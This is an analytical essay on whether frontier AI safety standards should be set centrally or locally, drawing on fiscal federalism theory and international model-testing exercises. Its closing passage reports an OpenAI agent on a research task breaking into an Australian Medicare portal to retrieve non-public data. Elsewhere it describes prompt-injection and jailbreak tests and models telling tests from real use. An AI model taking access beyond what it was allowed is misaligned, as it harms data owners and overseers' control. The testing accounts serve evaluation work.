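# Common safety standards for frontier AI when local regulators know more about local risk

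## The choice between common and local safety standards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Governments have begun to write safety standards for frontier AI, which are binding requirements on how developers test, secure and release a model and on how others may use it. In a federation, more than one level of government can write these standards. Both Congress and the American states can, and so can both the European Union and its members. Sovereign countries can also agree to binding standards. The centre is the authority that could set a rule for all jurisdictions, and a local regulator is the authority of one jurisdiction below it. The question is how much of the standard the centre should set when local regulators may know more than it does about the risks on their own territory.

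Suppose two jurisdictions, A and B, use the same model in their hospitals. In A, staff use it through twenty-year-old records software and write to it in a language it handles badly. B's hospitals have current software and good defences, and their staff write in a language the model handles well. In A, the model is much more likely to misread a clinical note and suggest the wrong dose, and an attacker is much more likely to use it to find a hole in the software. A's regulator knows all this because it has inspected the hospitals, but the centre has not inspected them and lacks this knowledge.

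The centre considers a rule that no hospital may use the model until someone has tested it in the local language and the hospital has replaced its old software. The rule prevents injuries in A, but in B it mostly delays a useful tool and adds paperwork. Without the rule, B gains while A's patients carry the risk. The model is identical in both places, but its deployment risk, which is the expected harm from using it in a particular place, differs.

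Conditions of use differ widely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report* that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also describe performance as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. These findings don't measure deployment risk, but together they make it unlikely that one model is equally safe everywhere.

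### What a frontier AI safety standard requires

Legislators have settled on a fairly short list of duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares nine frameworks as they stood in mid-2026: six bills from American states, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that AI companies signed at Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer should write a safety framework (a document that names the severe harms the developer looks for and its measures against them), publish at least a redacted version, assess each model's risks and reduce them.

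Assessing the risks mainly means testing for dangerous capabilities. Testers try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or could carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with little human control. Most of the American bills add loss of control over the model, and the EU code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The frameworks differ on who should check the developer's work. Illinois requires developers to use an outside evaluator, whereas California and New York ask them only to disclose whether they used one.

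Every framework in the comparison except Anthropic's requires protection of model weights against theft or unauthorised access. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary more. California's law gives a developer 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and New York's gives 72 hours. The EU code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

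Conditions on release come last. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, argued that the results of the risk assessment should decide whether and how a developer deploys a model, and that the developer should repeat the assessment when significant new information turns up. The possible outcomes range from unrestricted release, to release with added safeguards, to no release. A condition on release can also depend on who receives the model. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

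Two standards can impose the same duties but cover very different models and harms. California's law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and whose developer had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU applies its heaviest duties from 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can designate smaller models as well. According to estimates the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026, three models were above the higher computing threshold and about fifteen more were between the two. The definitions of harm also differ widely. The current American bills define catastrophe by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, while the EU's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person. The harm from a wrong dose in one of A's hospitals would fall far below the American thresholds. A legislature could therefore adopt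 all the duties on California's list without addressing the most local part of A's problem.

Local risks call for rules on how a model is used, which differ from rules on the model itself. A rule on the model binds the developer and governs work done once for all customers, such as testing for weapons knowledge or securing the weights. Separate versions of such a rule for each jurisdiction seem unlikely to achieve much, because a thief who copies the weights in the laxest jurisdiction has the same model as everyone else. A rule on use binds, for example, a hospital or the company that sells it the software. It can require a doctor to check each suggestion, or forbid the tool in languages in which nobody has tested it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers offer one model to all sectors at once, and that other firms can build it into many different products, some in safety-critical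 fields. One rule on a model may therefore apply across thousands of uses that have little in common.

The line between common and local standards is not always clear, because whether a model is safe depends partly on where and how people use it. A safety case makes this explicit. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context", and they require the developer to specify the conditions under which the argument holds. However, they note that for frontier AI the context will often be very broad, with many users and open-ended access. They sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and ask whether the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. Such an argument could be sound, and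 A's regulator could still learn nothing from it about A's hospitals.

### Four ways to divide the authority

Standards vary in many respects at once, but it helps to think of a single scale from loose to strict. Four arrangements for setting the level are worth comparing:

1. Local choice: each local regulator sets the standard for its own jurisdiction.
2. A uniform standard: the centre sets one requirement, equally strict everywhere, and no jurisdiction may tighten or loosen it.
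3. A common minimum, or floor: the centre sets a requirement that every jurisdiction must meet and may exceed.
4. Central standards that vary with local reports: each local regulator tells the centre how large its risk is, and the centre then sets a binding standard for each jurisdiction according to the answers.

A uniform standard sets a floor and a ceiling at the same level, where a ceiling limits how strict a jurisdiction's own rule may be. People use "harmonisation" more loosely, to mean either making rules identical or making them more alike. A common minimum only makes them more alike.

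In the hospital case, local choice lets A's regulator hold the model back while B's allows it, and each rule suits its own hospitals. In the attacker case, however, B's rule can expose A to harm. Suppose B's regulator allows a developer to release the model with weak safeguards against hacking. Someone in B can then use it to attack the old software in A, and A's regulator has no power over a release in B. This is a spillover, a harm or benefit of one jurisdiction's rule that falls on people outside it. Real incidents have crossed borders in this way. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, mentions intrusions by agents of OpenAI, an American company, into an Australian government portal and American government sites.

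Spillovers distort the standards that local regulators choose. If the developer has its offices in B, stronger safeguards reduce jobs and tax revenue in B, while many of the hospitals they protect are in A. A regulator who answers only to B's residents will tend to pick a weaker standard than one who counted the losses in both places. Local bias is the gap between the standard that is best for everyone and the one that a local regulator would choose. It can also make standards too strict, for example where a regulator would take the blame for any accident and most of the tool's benefit would go to people elsewhere.

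A uniform standard removes the local regulator's choice and the bias that comes with it, but the centre must then pick one level for two different places. The level that suits A makes patients in B wait unnecessarily, while the level that suits B exposes patients in A to too much risk. A level in between is still too strict for B and too lax for A, but by a smaller margin in each case.

With a common minimum, the centre can set the level that B needs and leave A to add its own requirements. This looks like the better choice for these two hospital systems. But it depends on A's regulator using that freedom, and it does not help a jurisdiction for which the minimum is already too strict.

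Central standards that vary with local reports could in principle do better still, since the centre would set a strict rule for A and a loose one for B and could also take account of the attacker. But the centre has to rely on what the two regulators report. What A's regulator knows about the hospitals is private information, which the centre cannot observe or verify because it cannot inspect every hospital cheaply. A's regulator may therefore distort its report, playing the risk down to get the tool quickly or exaggerating it in the hope of central money to replace the software.

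### Two gaps in information

Debates about AI regulation often refer to an information problem without separating two gaps that have different remedies.

The information gap that gets most attention is between developers and regulators of every kind. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what went wrong inside the company, and a government learns these things only if the developer tells it or someone finds out. Anderljung and colleagues treat "visibility" for regulators as one of three building blocks of frontier regulation, and propose disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection to provide it. The EU has begun to use such powers. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI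 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report from the news outlet Rapporteur that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents occurred, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Disclosure can reveal only what developers know, and they do not know everything about their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

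The choice between common and local standards depends on the other gap, between what the centre knows and what local regulators know. This gap concerns local conditions, such as how old the hospital software is, which languages the staff write in, whether anyone checks the output, and how quickly an ambulance service could recover from an attack. If every developer gave all its test results to every regulator in the world, the centre would know what the model can do but still not know the condition of state A's hospitals. A centre with a perfect survey of hospitals could also miss a capability that a developer had concealed or overlooked.

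Developers' knowledge of their models and local regulators' knowledge of local risks call for different remedies. Audits, reporting duties and penalties for false statements apply to developers. To use local knowledge, the central regulator can leave decisions to local regulators or try to get honest reports from them. The plentiful evidence that developers know more than governments therefore doesn't support local authority, because a state regulator may know as little about a model as a federal one, or less. The argument for local authority also assumes that local regulators know their own deployment risks better than the central regulator could, which may not be true of an office with a small staff and no record of how its hospitals use AI.

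### Where the choice arises, and where the theory comes from

The choice arises in practice in at least three settings. In the EU, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but the Union's requirements for AI in medical devices start only in August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though states could still regulate deployers and users. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed to let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would move the bill from a nearly uniform standard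 towards a common minimum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that her Republican co-sponsor had not signed on to the changes. At a debate on 1 December, a technology lobbyist asked for one national standard, while a Utah legislator wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep matters such as fraud and deepfakes (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Between countries there is much less authority to divide, because no central regulator exists unless they create one. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for warnings of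 serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. That is some way short of a common standard, and President Trump said in November that his country opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja.

The theory predates these disputes and comes from economists working on other problems. Wallace Oates, in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), set out conditions under which local provision of a public service does better than a single national level. Environmental economists applied the same question to pollution, which can drift across borders and which a state may regulate less strictly to attract industry. Most relevant to the hospital case, Alistair Ulph modeled a federal government that must set environmental policy for its member states without knowing how much damage pollution causes in each one, although the states themselves know. Applying his model to frontier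 AI means substituting deployment risk for pollution damage. That substitution is an inference, and it holds only to the extent that the risk from an AI system in a hospital resembles the damage from a polluting factory.

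## When a uniform standard does better than local choice

The economic case for local standards starts from the decentralisation theorem, which Oates set out in *Fiscal Federalism*. He compared two ways of providing a public service such as clean drinking water. In one, each jurisdiction gets the level that is efficient for its own residents, beyond which further improvement would cost them more than it is worth. In the other, every jurisdiction gets the same level. According to the theorem, as quoted in Lockwood's *Fiscal Decentralization* (2005), people are at least as well off with the efficient local levels as with any single level, and typically better off. This holds if central provision saves no money and no jurisdiction's level affects people elsewhere.

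Under the stated conditions, no level can suit A's residents better than the one that is efficient for them, and the same is true for B. If those levels differ, a single level must be wrong for at least one of the two.

A uniform standard can do better when one jurisdiction's choice harms another. B's lenient rule on releasing models may be efficient for B's residents but bad once the harm to A is counted. A uniform standard can also do better when central provision saves money. Fifty authorities might each pay for work that one could do once, such as testing a model for weapons knowledge, and the duplicated cost could exceed the gain from fitting standards to local conditions. The theorem also compares the uniform level with efficient local levels, which local governments may not choose.

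The theorem's strangest condition is that the centre must set the same level everywhere. If it could set a different level in each jurisdiction, it could copy every local choice and then correct the ones that hurt neighbours. It would never do worse than the local governments, so the theorem would give no reason to prefer local choice.

Lockwood restates the result for two regions. Without spillovers, central and local provision are equally efficient if the regions are identical, and local provision is better if they differ. With spillovers, central provision is better if the regions are identical. He gives no ranking for regions that differ and also affect one another, where the answer depends on the size of the differences and the spillovers. Frontier AI falls into this last category, since conditions of use vary widely and attacks cross borders.

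*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) sorts pollutants by where their effects fall. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so no jurisdiction controls its own outcome and a central authority has to set the limit. Contaminated drinking water harms almost only the people who drink it, which favours local standards. Most pollutants harm both the place that emits them and its neighbours. Oates argues that the efficient level for these will still generally differ from place to place, so a uniform standard is wrong as well. The choice is then between "suboptimal local decisions" and "inefficient uniform national standards", and he thinks theory alone is not enough to tell which is better.

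Frontier AI seems to have examples of each kind, though this is an inference. Stolen model weights resemble carbon dioxide because the theft is equally dangerous wherever it happens. A wrong dose in one of A's hospitals resembles contaminated water because the harm is local. A model released in B with weak safeguards against hacking harms people in both places.

### Why a centre might set only one level

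Economists have criticised the assumption of uniformity for decades. Lockwood calls it "ad hoc" and false if taken literally, since central governments often spend different amounts per head in different regions. Mookherjee (2015) observes in *Political Decentralization* that nobody explained in the early theory why a centre could not vary its provision. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, finds that Oates made the assumption true by definition because he counted a centre that varied its provision as a federal system. Breton also gives counterexamples. Canada's federal government runs different fisheries policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and a French prefect can adapt a national policy to local conditions. He cites the economist Paul Seabright's weaker claim that centralised systems tend to be more uniform than decentralised ones, but doubts that even this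 holds for federations.

Oates later gave two reasons why a central government tends to provide the same level of a service everywhere. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002), he wrote that a central agency has trouble finding out what people in each locality want and what level would be efficient there. Even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give some areas more than others. Boffa, Piolatto and Ponzetto, in *Political Centralization and Government Accountability*, give a reason to require uniformity. In their model, a central government with discretion favours regions whose voters watch it closely and neglects the rest, so centralisation can raise welfare only if a rule obliges the government to treat all regions alike.

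The information problem is the most relevant to AI. Suppose the centre could lawfully set a strict standard for one jurisdiction and a loose one for another, and no voter would object. It knows that some hospital systems are fragile and others robust, but it can't tell which are which. Varying the standard at random would do more harm than good, so it sets one level for all. Private information is therefore enough to explain a uniform standard, even when there is no legal or political obstacle to varying it.

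The explanation has limits, because a centre can still vary its rules according to things it can observe, such as the size of a hospital, and can ask for information it lacks. Klibanoff and Poitevin (2022) point out that an imperfectly informed central authority has to extract information from the informed parties before it can regulate, so comparing central with decentralised regulation is "not trivial". Janeba and Wilson (2010), in *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition*, note that economists do not have a good understanding of why local governments would know more.

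### The spread of local risk and the size of local bias

A simple model measures the two kinds of error on the same scale. Oates did not propose this model, and applying it to frontier AI is an inference.

Each jurisdiction i has a best standard θᵢ (theta), a number from 0 (loosest) to 1 (strictest). It is the best level for everyone, including people elsewhere, and only the local regulator knows it. If the standard in force is s, the loss in that jurisdiction is (s − θᵢ)². Tripling the error from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore raises the loss ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09.

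Squaring the error has a standard justification. Suppose each extra step of strictness prevents slightly less harm than the one before and costs slightly more, with both changing linearly. At θᵢ, the next step's cost equals its benefit. Away from θᵢ, the gap between cost and benefit grows in proportion to the distance. The total loss is the area of a triangle whose base is that distance and whose height is that gap, so it grows with the square of the distance. Janeba and Wilson use triangles of this sort to measure losses from badly chosen levels of public goods.

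Under local choice, the regulator knows θᵢ but ignores the effects on people elsewhere, so it sets the standard at θᵢ − b, where b is its local bias. The loss is b² in every jurisdiction, however much the jurisdictions differ. A negative b makes the standard too strict and causes the same loss as a positive b of the same size.

Under a uniform standard s, some jurisdictions get too much and others too little. The average loss is

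(s − m)² + Var(θ),

where m is the average of the best standards and Var(θ) is their variance, the average squared distance from m. The centre can remove the (s − m)² term by setting s equal to m. For this it needs to know only the average, and it can remain ignorant of where any particular jurisdiction stands. Nothing it can do with a single level removes the variance. The uniform standard therefore does better when

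Var(θ) < b².

Suppose the best standard is 0.8 for hospital system A and 0.2 for hospital system B. A uniform standard of 0.5 misses each by 0.3, for a loss of 0.09 in each system. If b is 0.1, A's regulator chooses 0.7 and B's chooses 0.1, for a loss of only 0.01 in each. Both regulators are too lax, but their errors are much smaller than the centre's.

If there are many jurisdictions and their best standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Local choice and the uniform standard then do equally well when b is the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29.

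| Local bias b | Average loss, local choice | Average loss, uniform standard | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | Local choice |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | Local choice |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | Uniform standard, narrowly |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | Uniform standard |

The result at 0.3 is fragile because it assumes that the centre sets the standard at exactly the average. If the centre chooses 0.6 instead of 0.5, its loss rises to 0.093 and local choice is slightly better again. Politics could move the standard further from the average. Janeba and Wilson model a legislature in which a bare majority of regions controls central policy and favours itself. If the riskier half of the jurisdictions set the uniform standard at 0.75 to suit themselves, the average loss would be 0.146, and local choice would be better for any bias below about 0.38.

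Local rules have a further cost when they differ, because developers and regulators have to deal with many versions. Call this cost k, averaged over jurisdictions and in the same units as the other losses. A uniform standard avoids it, so the condition becomes

Var(θ) < b² + k.

Setting k to 0.05 lowers the break-even bias from 0.29 to about 0.18. Oates gives the example of car manufacturers, who would have to spend a great deal to build fifty variants for fifty states' emissions limits. He adds that two standards might work instead of one, as they did when California set stricter limits than the rest of the country.

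In the model, two standards can do better than one if the centre can observe which jurisdictions belong in the lower half of the range and which in the upper half. Setting 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half cuts the average loss from 1/12 to 1/48, or about 0.021. Local choice then has to keep its bias below 0.14 to compete, even before compliance costs are counted. A little public information about local conditions therefore weakens the case for local choice considerably.

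For frontier AI, k probably depends on the type of rule. A developer that faces different incident-reporting deadlines in California and New York can meet the shorter one in both states at little extra cost. Following fifty incompatible testing procedures would cost far more, and producing fifty versions of a model would cost even more than that.

### Why local knowledge does not settle the question

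In every case so far, the local regulator has known θᵢ perfectly and the centre has known only the average. Local choice was still far better than the uniform standard at b = 0.1 and far worse at b = 0.4. Local knowledge is less valuable when the best standards vary less from place to place. If they ran from 0.4 to 0.6, their variance would be about 0.003, and a centre that set 0.5 everywhere would beat perfectly informed regulators with a bias of 0.1.

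So even if A's regulator understands A's hospitals better than any federal office does, A should not necessarily set its own standard. That also depends on whether A's best standard is far from everyone else's, and how far A's regulator would depart from that best standard.

More elaborate models give similar results. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) summarises work by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who modelled central decisions as made by a legislature instead of assuming they must be uniform. They found that local provision was better when spillovers were weak and central provision was better when they were strong. Brueckner later studied competition for investment, which can lead local governments to provide too little. In his examples, decentralisation did better when communities' preferences differed enough or when investment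 responded only weakly to taxes. Oates describes simulations by List and Mason in which pollution crossed borders and changed over time. Local standards could beat a uniform one if jurisdictions differed significantly and initial pollution was not too high.

Economists have modelled the loss from uniform standards far more often than they have measured it. Oates knew of only one study that had put a money value on it. That study, by Dinan and colleagues (1999), examined American limits on certain radioactive contaminants in drinking water. Treatment costs far less per household in a large system than in a small one. Even when they valued each avoided cancer at $10 million, households on the smallest systems lost $650 or more a year under the uniform limit. Only the largest category of systems gained overall.

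That loss arose mainly because compliance costs differed, as they can in AI. Two hospital systems that face the same risk from a model may still need different standards if only one can afford to have a doctor check every output. But the size of a water system is publicly known, so private information doesn't explain why the limit was uniform. The pressure for equal treatment that Oates describes may explain it better.

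The evidence on local bias is also indirect. When the Reagan administration returned some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, the studies that Oates reviews found no general slide in standards, and one found more spending on pollution control than earlier trends predicted. But research on endangered species found that, compared with the federal government, states spent less on species that need large habitats or stand in the way of development. People everywhere benefit when a species survives, while the state bears much of the cost. These findings suggest that b is small where residents receive most of the benefit of a rule and larger where outsiders do. If the same holds for AI, a state will be a better judge of doctors' checks in its own hospitals than of safeguards against attacks on hospitals elsewhere. However, these studies did not measure b for AI, and the American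 states of the 1980s are a weak guide to it.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

In the model, a standard that is too lax by 0.3 is as bad as one that is too strict by 0.3. That is doubtful where laxity can kill people and strictness mostly causes delay. Suppose instead that laxity does four times as much harm as an equal degree of excess strictness. With the best standards again running evenly from 0 to 1, the centre's best single level rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If local regulators lean towards laxity, the break-even bias falls from 0.29 to about 0.19, so the uniform standard does better than local choice at smaller biases. If they lean towards strictness, it rises to about 0.38, because their mistakes are now the less harmful kind. A centre worried about laxity could also set only a minimum and let jurisdictions exceed it, but the comparison leaves out that option.

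The centre in the model also cannot ask local regulators for θᵢ. If it could, and they answered honestly, it could set each jurisdiction's standard at exactly the right level and reduce the loss to zero. Their honesty would depend on how they expected the centre to use their answers.

The model also assumes that rules do not affect one another. Spillovers enter it only by making b larger, so a stronger spillover always favours the uniform standard. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenburger, 2008) shows that a stronger spillover can instead shrink the advantage of centralisation if local governments would provide more of a public good than the centre, because more people then benefit from the higher local provision. Rules can also interact through the companies that follow them. If a developer builds one product to satisfy the strictest jurisdiction, B's patients will get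 a product that meets A's standard whatever B's regulator decides. And if B loosens its rule to attract the developer, A may feel obliged to do the same, so the bias itself depends on what other regulators do.

Finally, the model assumes that the local regulator knows θᵢ exactly. A real regulator has to estimate it, and the variance of its random errors, v, raises its loss to b² + v. With a bias (b) of 0.1 and no compliance cost, local choice does better than the uniform standard as long as the regulator's typical error is below about 0.27. A centre that knows only the average has a typical error of 0.29, so a regulator with little bias needs to know only slightly more than the centre. With a bias of 0.25, the regulator's typical error has to be below about 0.14.

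## Who knows what about frontier AI risk

Local choice does well in the model above only if a local regulator can estimate its own best standard fairly accurately. Ulph's model assumes that it can. For frontier AI, this estimate requires knowledge of both the AI system and local conditions, and different people know about each.

Suppose the attacker gets into A's hospitals through the old software and locks the files, so patients miss their treatment. The expected harm depends on what the model can do, which safeguards it ships with, who uses it, what it can reach, and who suffers if the attack works.

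The developer knows most about what the model can do. A central evaluator, such as a national testing institute, can check the developer's results if it gets access to the model. A's health regulator could buy a subscription and try some prompts, but it is unlikely to employ people who can measure how well a model breaks into computer networks.

The developer designs the safeguards too, but it can overestimate them. OpenAI said it had safeguarded GPT-5, its leading model of August 2025. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, nevertheless found several jailbreaks, or ways around the model's refusals. A local regulator can contribute most where a safeguard works in English but fails in the language that people in A speak.

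Knowledge of who uses the model is more scattered. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can read its logs. But a hospital may reach the model through another company's software, and anyone can run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, without the developer noticing. A's regulator can ask its hospitals which tools they use, but it can't learn what the attacker uses this way, and the attacker may live anywhere.

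The hospital's own technicians know best what an attacker could reach. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* advises agencies that frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. A central office can know this without knowing which programs each hospital still runs, and A's regulator may not know either unless it has inspected. But when thousands of organisations run the same software, an outsider can find a weakness in all of them at once. In October 2026, Australian officials took down and patched several government websites after researchers abroad had used AI to find holes in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

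The hospital and A's regulator are best placed to judge the consequences because they know whether staff can go back to paper records and how far away the next emergency department is. In the wrong-dose case, they can also see the injured patient.

Even where the relevant knowledge lies with those who oversee the use of a model, a national sector regulator may have more of it than a state government. Greg Sadler, who led a 2025 review of Australian law with 64 experts, said nobody disputed that the medicines regulator was best placed to manage AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. Both are national agencies that know their sector. The experts found that no regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose models, according to the review's press release, which argues for new rules and was published on EIN Presswire.

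### What a central evaluator can test

Several governments have created institutes to test advanced models. Besides the British institute, they include the AI Office in the EU and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Central testing avoids duplicated work and makes it easier for testers to draw on secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know how people build that weapon, and governments keep much of this knowledge secret. A national institute can work with the agencies that hold it, while a state health department usually can't.

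Australia's response to the 2026 breach of a government health website shows the strength of this arrangement and its drawback for everyone outside it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister's department reviewed the incident with the country's AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, its signals intelligence agency. The government published the recommendations but withheld the report, so officials who rely on the published version learn what the government intends to do but not what the reviewers found. Information Age reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security was the reason for withholding it.

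*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a large joint testing exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes and government offices, with representatives from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, such as reading files or sending money. The British institute led a set of tests on cyberattacks, and the Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information.

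The testers gave two agents 79 fraud tasks and 79 leak tasks in nine languages. One agent used a large closed-weight model and the other a smaller open-weight model. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as a request to find a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Some leak tasks were innocent requests that could lead the agent to reveal sensitive information, such as posting a list of tweets when one included a password. Human annotators then read everything the agent had done and marked it as a pass or a fail.

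The agents failed most of the tasks, passing about 40% in English, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The larger model reached about 57% in its best language and the smaller one about 35%. In an earlier exercise, in which models only had to answer questions, the best results for particular models and risks were near 99%.

However, an agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent request or, in some of the tasks with a trap, by being unable to use the tools. The network first published these findings in July 2025, so they describe older models, and its members cared more about improving the method than about the scores. For A's hospitals, the main limitation is that every tool in the fraud and leak tests was simulated. This kept the agents from doing real damage, but the tests therefore measured behaviour in an invented office rather than in a hospital with twenty-year-old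 software.

Even so, the tests contained some local knowledge. Most of the tasks came from public collections, but Kenya's representatives wrote ten new fraud tasks, with matching tools, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Central evaluators can include local knowledge by asking local people to help design the tests.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The best evidence on how safeguards vary from place to place comes from an earlier exercise by the same network, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. It started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and produced more than 6,000 translations. Each participating institute had people read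 the answers in one to three languages and judge whether they were acceptable.

On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. (The network did not reveal which model was which.) Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The gap between the two models' averages was about as large, at 11 points, so for a hospital in A, the choice of model may matter as much as the language its staff write in.

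Some results were much worse than the averages. In the jailbreaking tests, annotators accepted only about half the answers of at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The two models differed by as much as 31 points on one type of harm in Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. A central evaluator who tested only in English and assumed that every other language was a little less safe would have underestimated some risks and overestimated others.

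A centre could try to close this gap by testing in every language with automatic marking. The network tested this approach by having a third model judge the same answers. The judge model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin and 8.3% of the French. The judge model's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The judge model approved the reply because it was factual and advised caution, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

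Other failures would be hard to spot without someone who reads the language. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, a model drifted into nonsense, switched to English and described the birthplace of an American film actress. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers might find rude, so a judge looking for a plain "no" could miss a refusal.

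Evaluators sometimes needed local knowledge as well as the language. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, had the prompts translated for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts described misuse in one setting but not in the other. The institute also complained that the automatic judge did not account for regional context. It found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often the models gave unacceptable answers, so local expertise mattered more here for grading answers correctly than for finding a weaker safeguard.

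These percentages call for some caution because the institutes mostly ran each test once and had few annotators per language, and both models date from 2024. In the later tests, agents were also slightly safer in English overall, but the UK AI Security Institute adds that the difference disappeared for some models and types of risk and reversed for others. The problem seems to have persisted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, reports that safety training can weaken outside English, especially in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. But the forum cites the network's joint testing as an example, so its conclusion is not wholly independent evidence.

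The forum covers the most dangerous uses of AI, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, which complicates the case for basing local authority on language. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but helps in Kiswahili, anyone with a translation program can get that help. Kiswahili speakers are best placed to find the weakness, but the harm could happen anywhere. The best remedy is therefore to share their knowledge with the developer and other governments. A separate Kenyan standard for the model would do little for people elsewhere. Local authority makes more sense when the harm falls only on people who speak the language, as when a model misreads a clinical note.

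Both exercises also provide little evidence about regulators below the national level, because the institutes that supplied the local expertise represent whole countries or the EU. These institutes are local compared with an international body but central compared with a state or province. Neither exercise compared hospitals with different software or staff, so common sense is still the main support for the claim that A's regulator knows its own hospitals better than the centre does.

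### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The records of who learned what, and when, are unusually complete. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file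 names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

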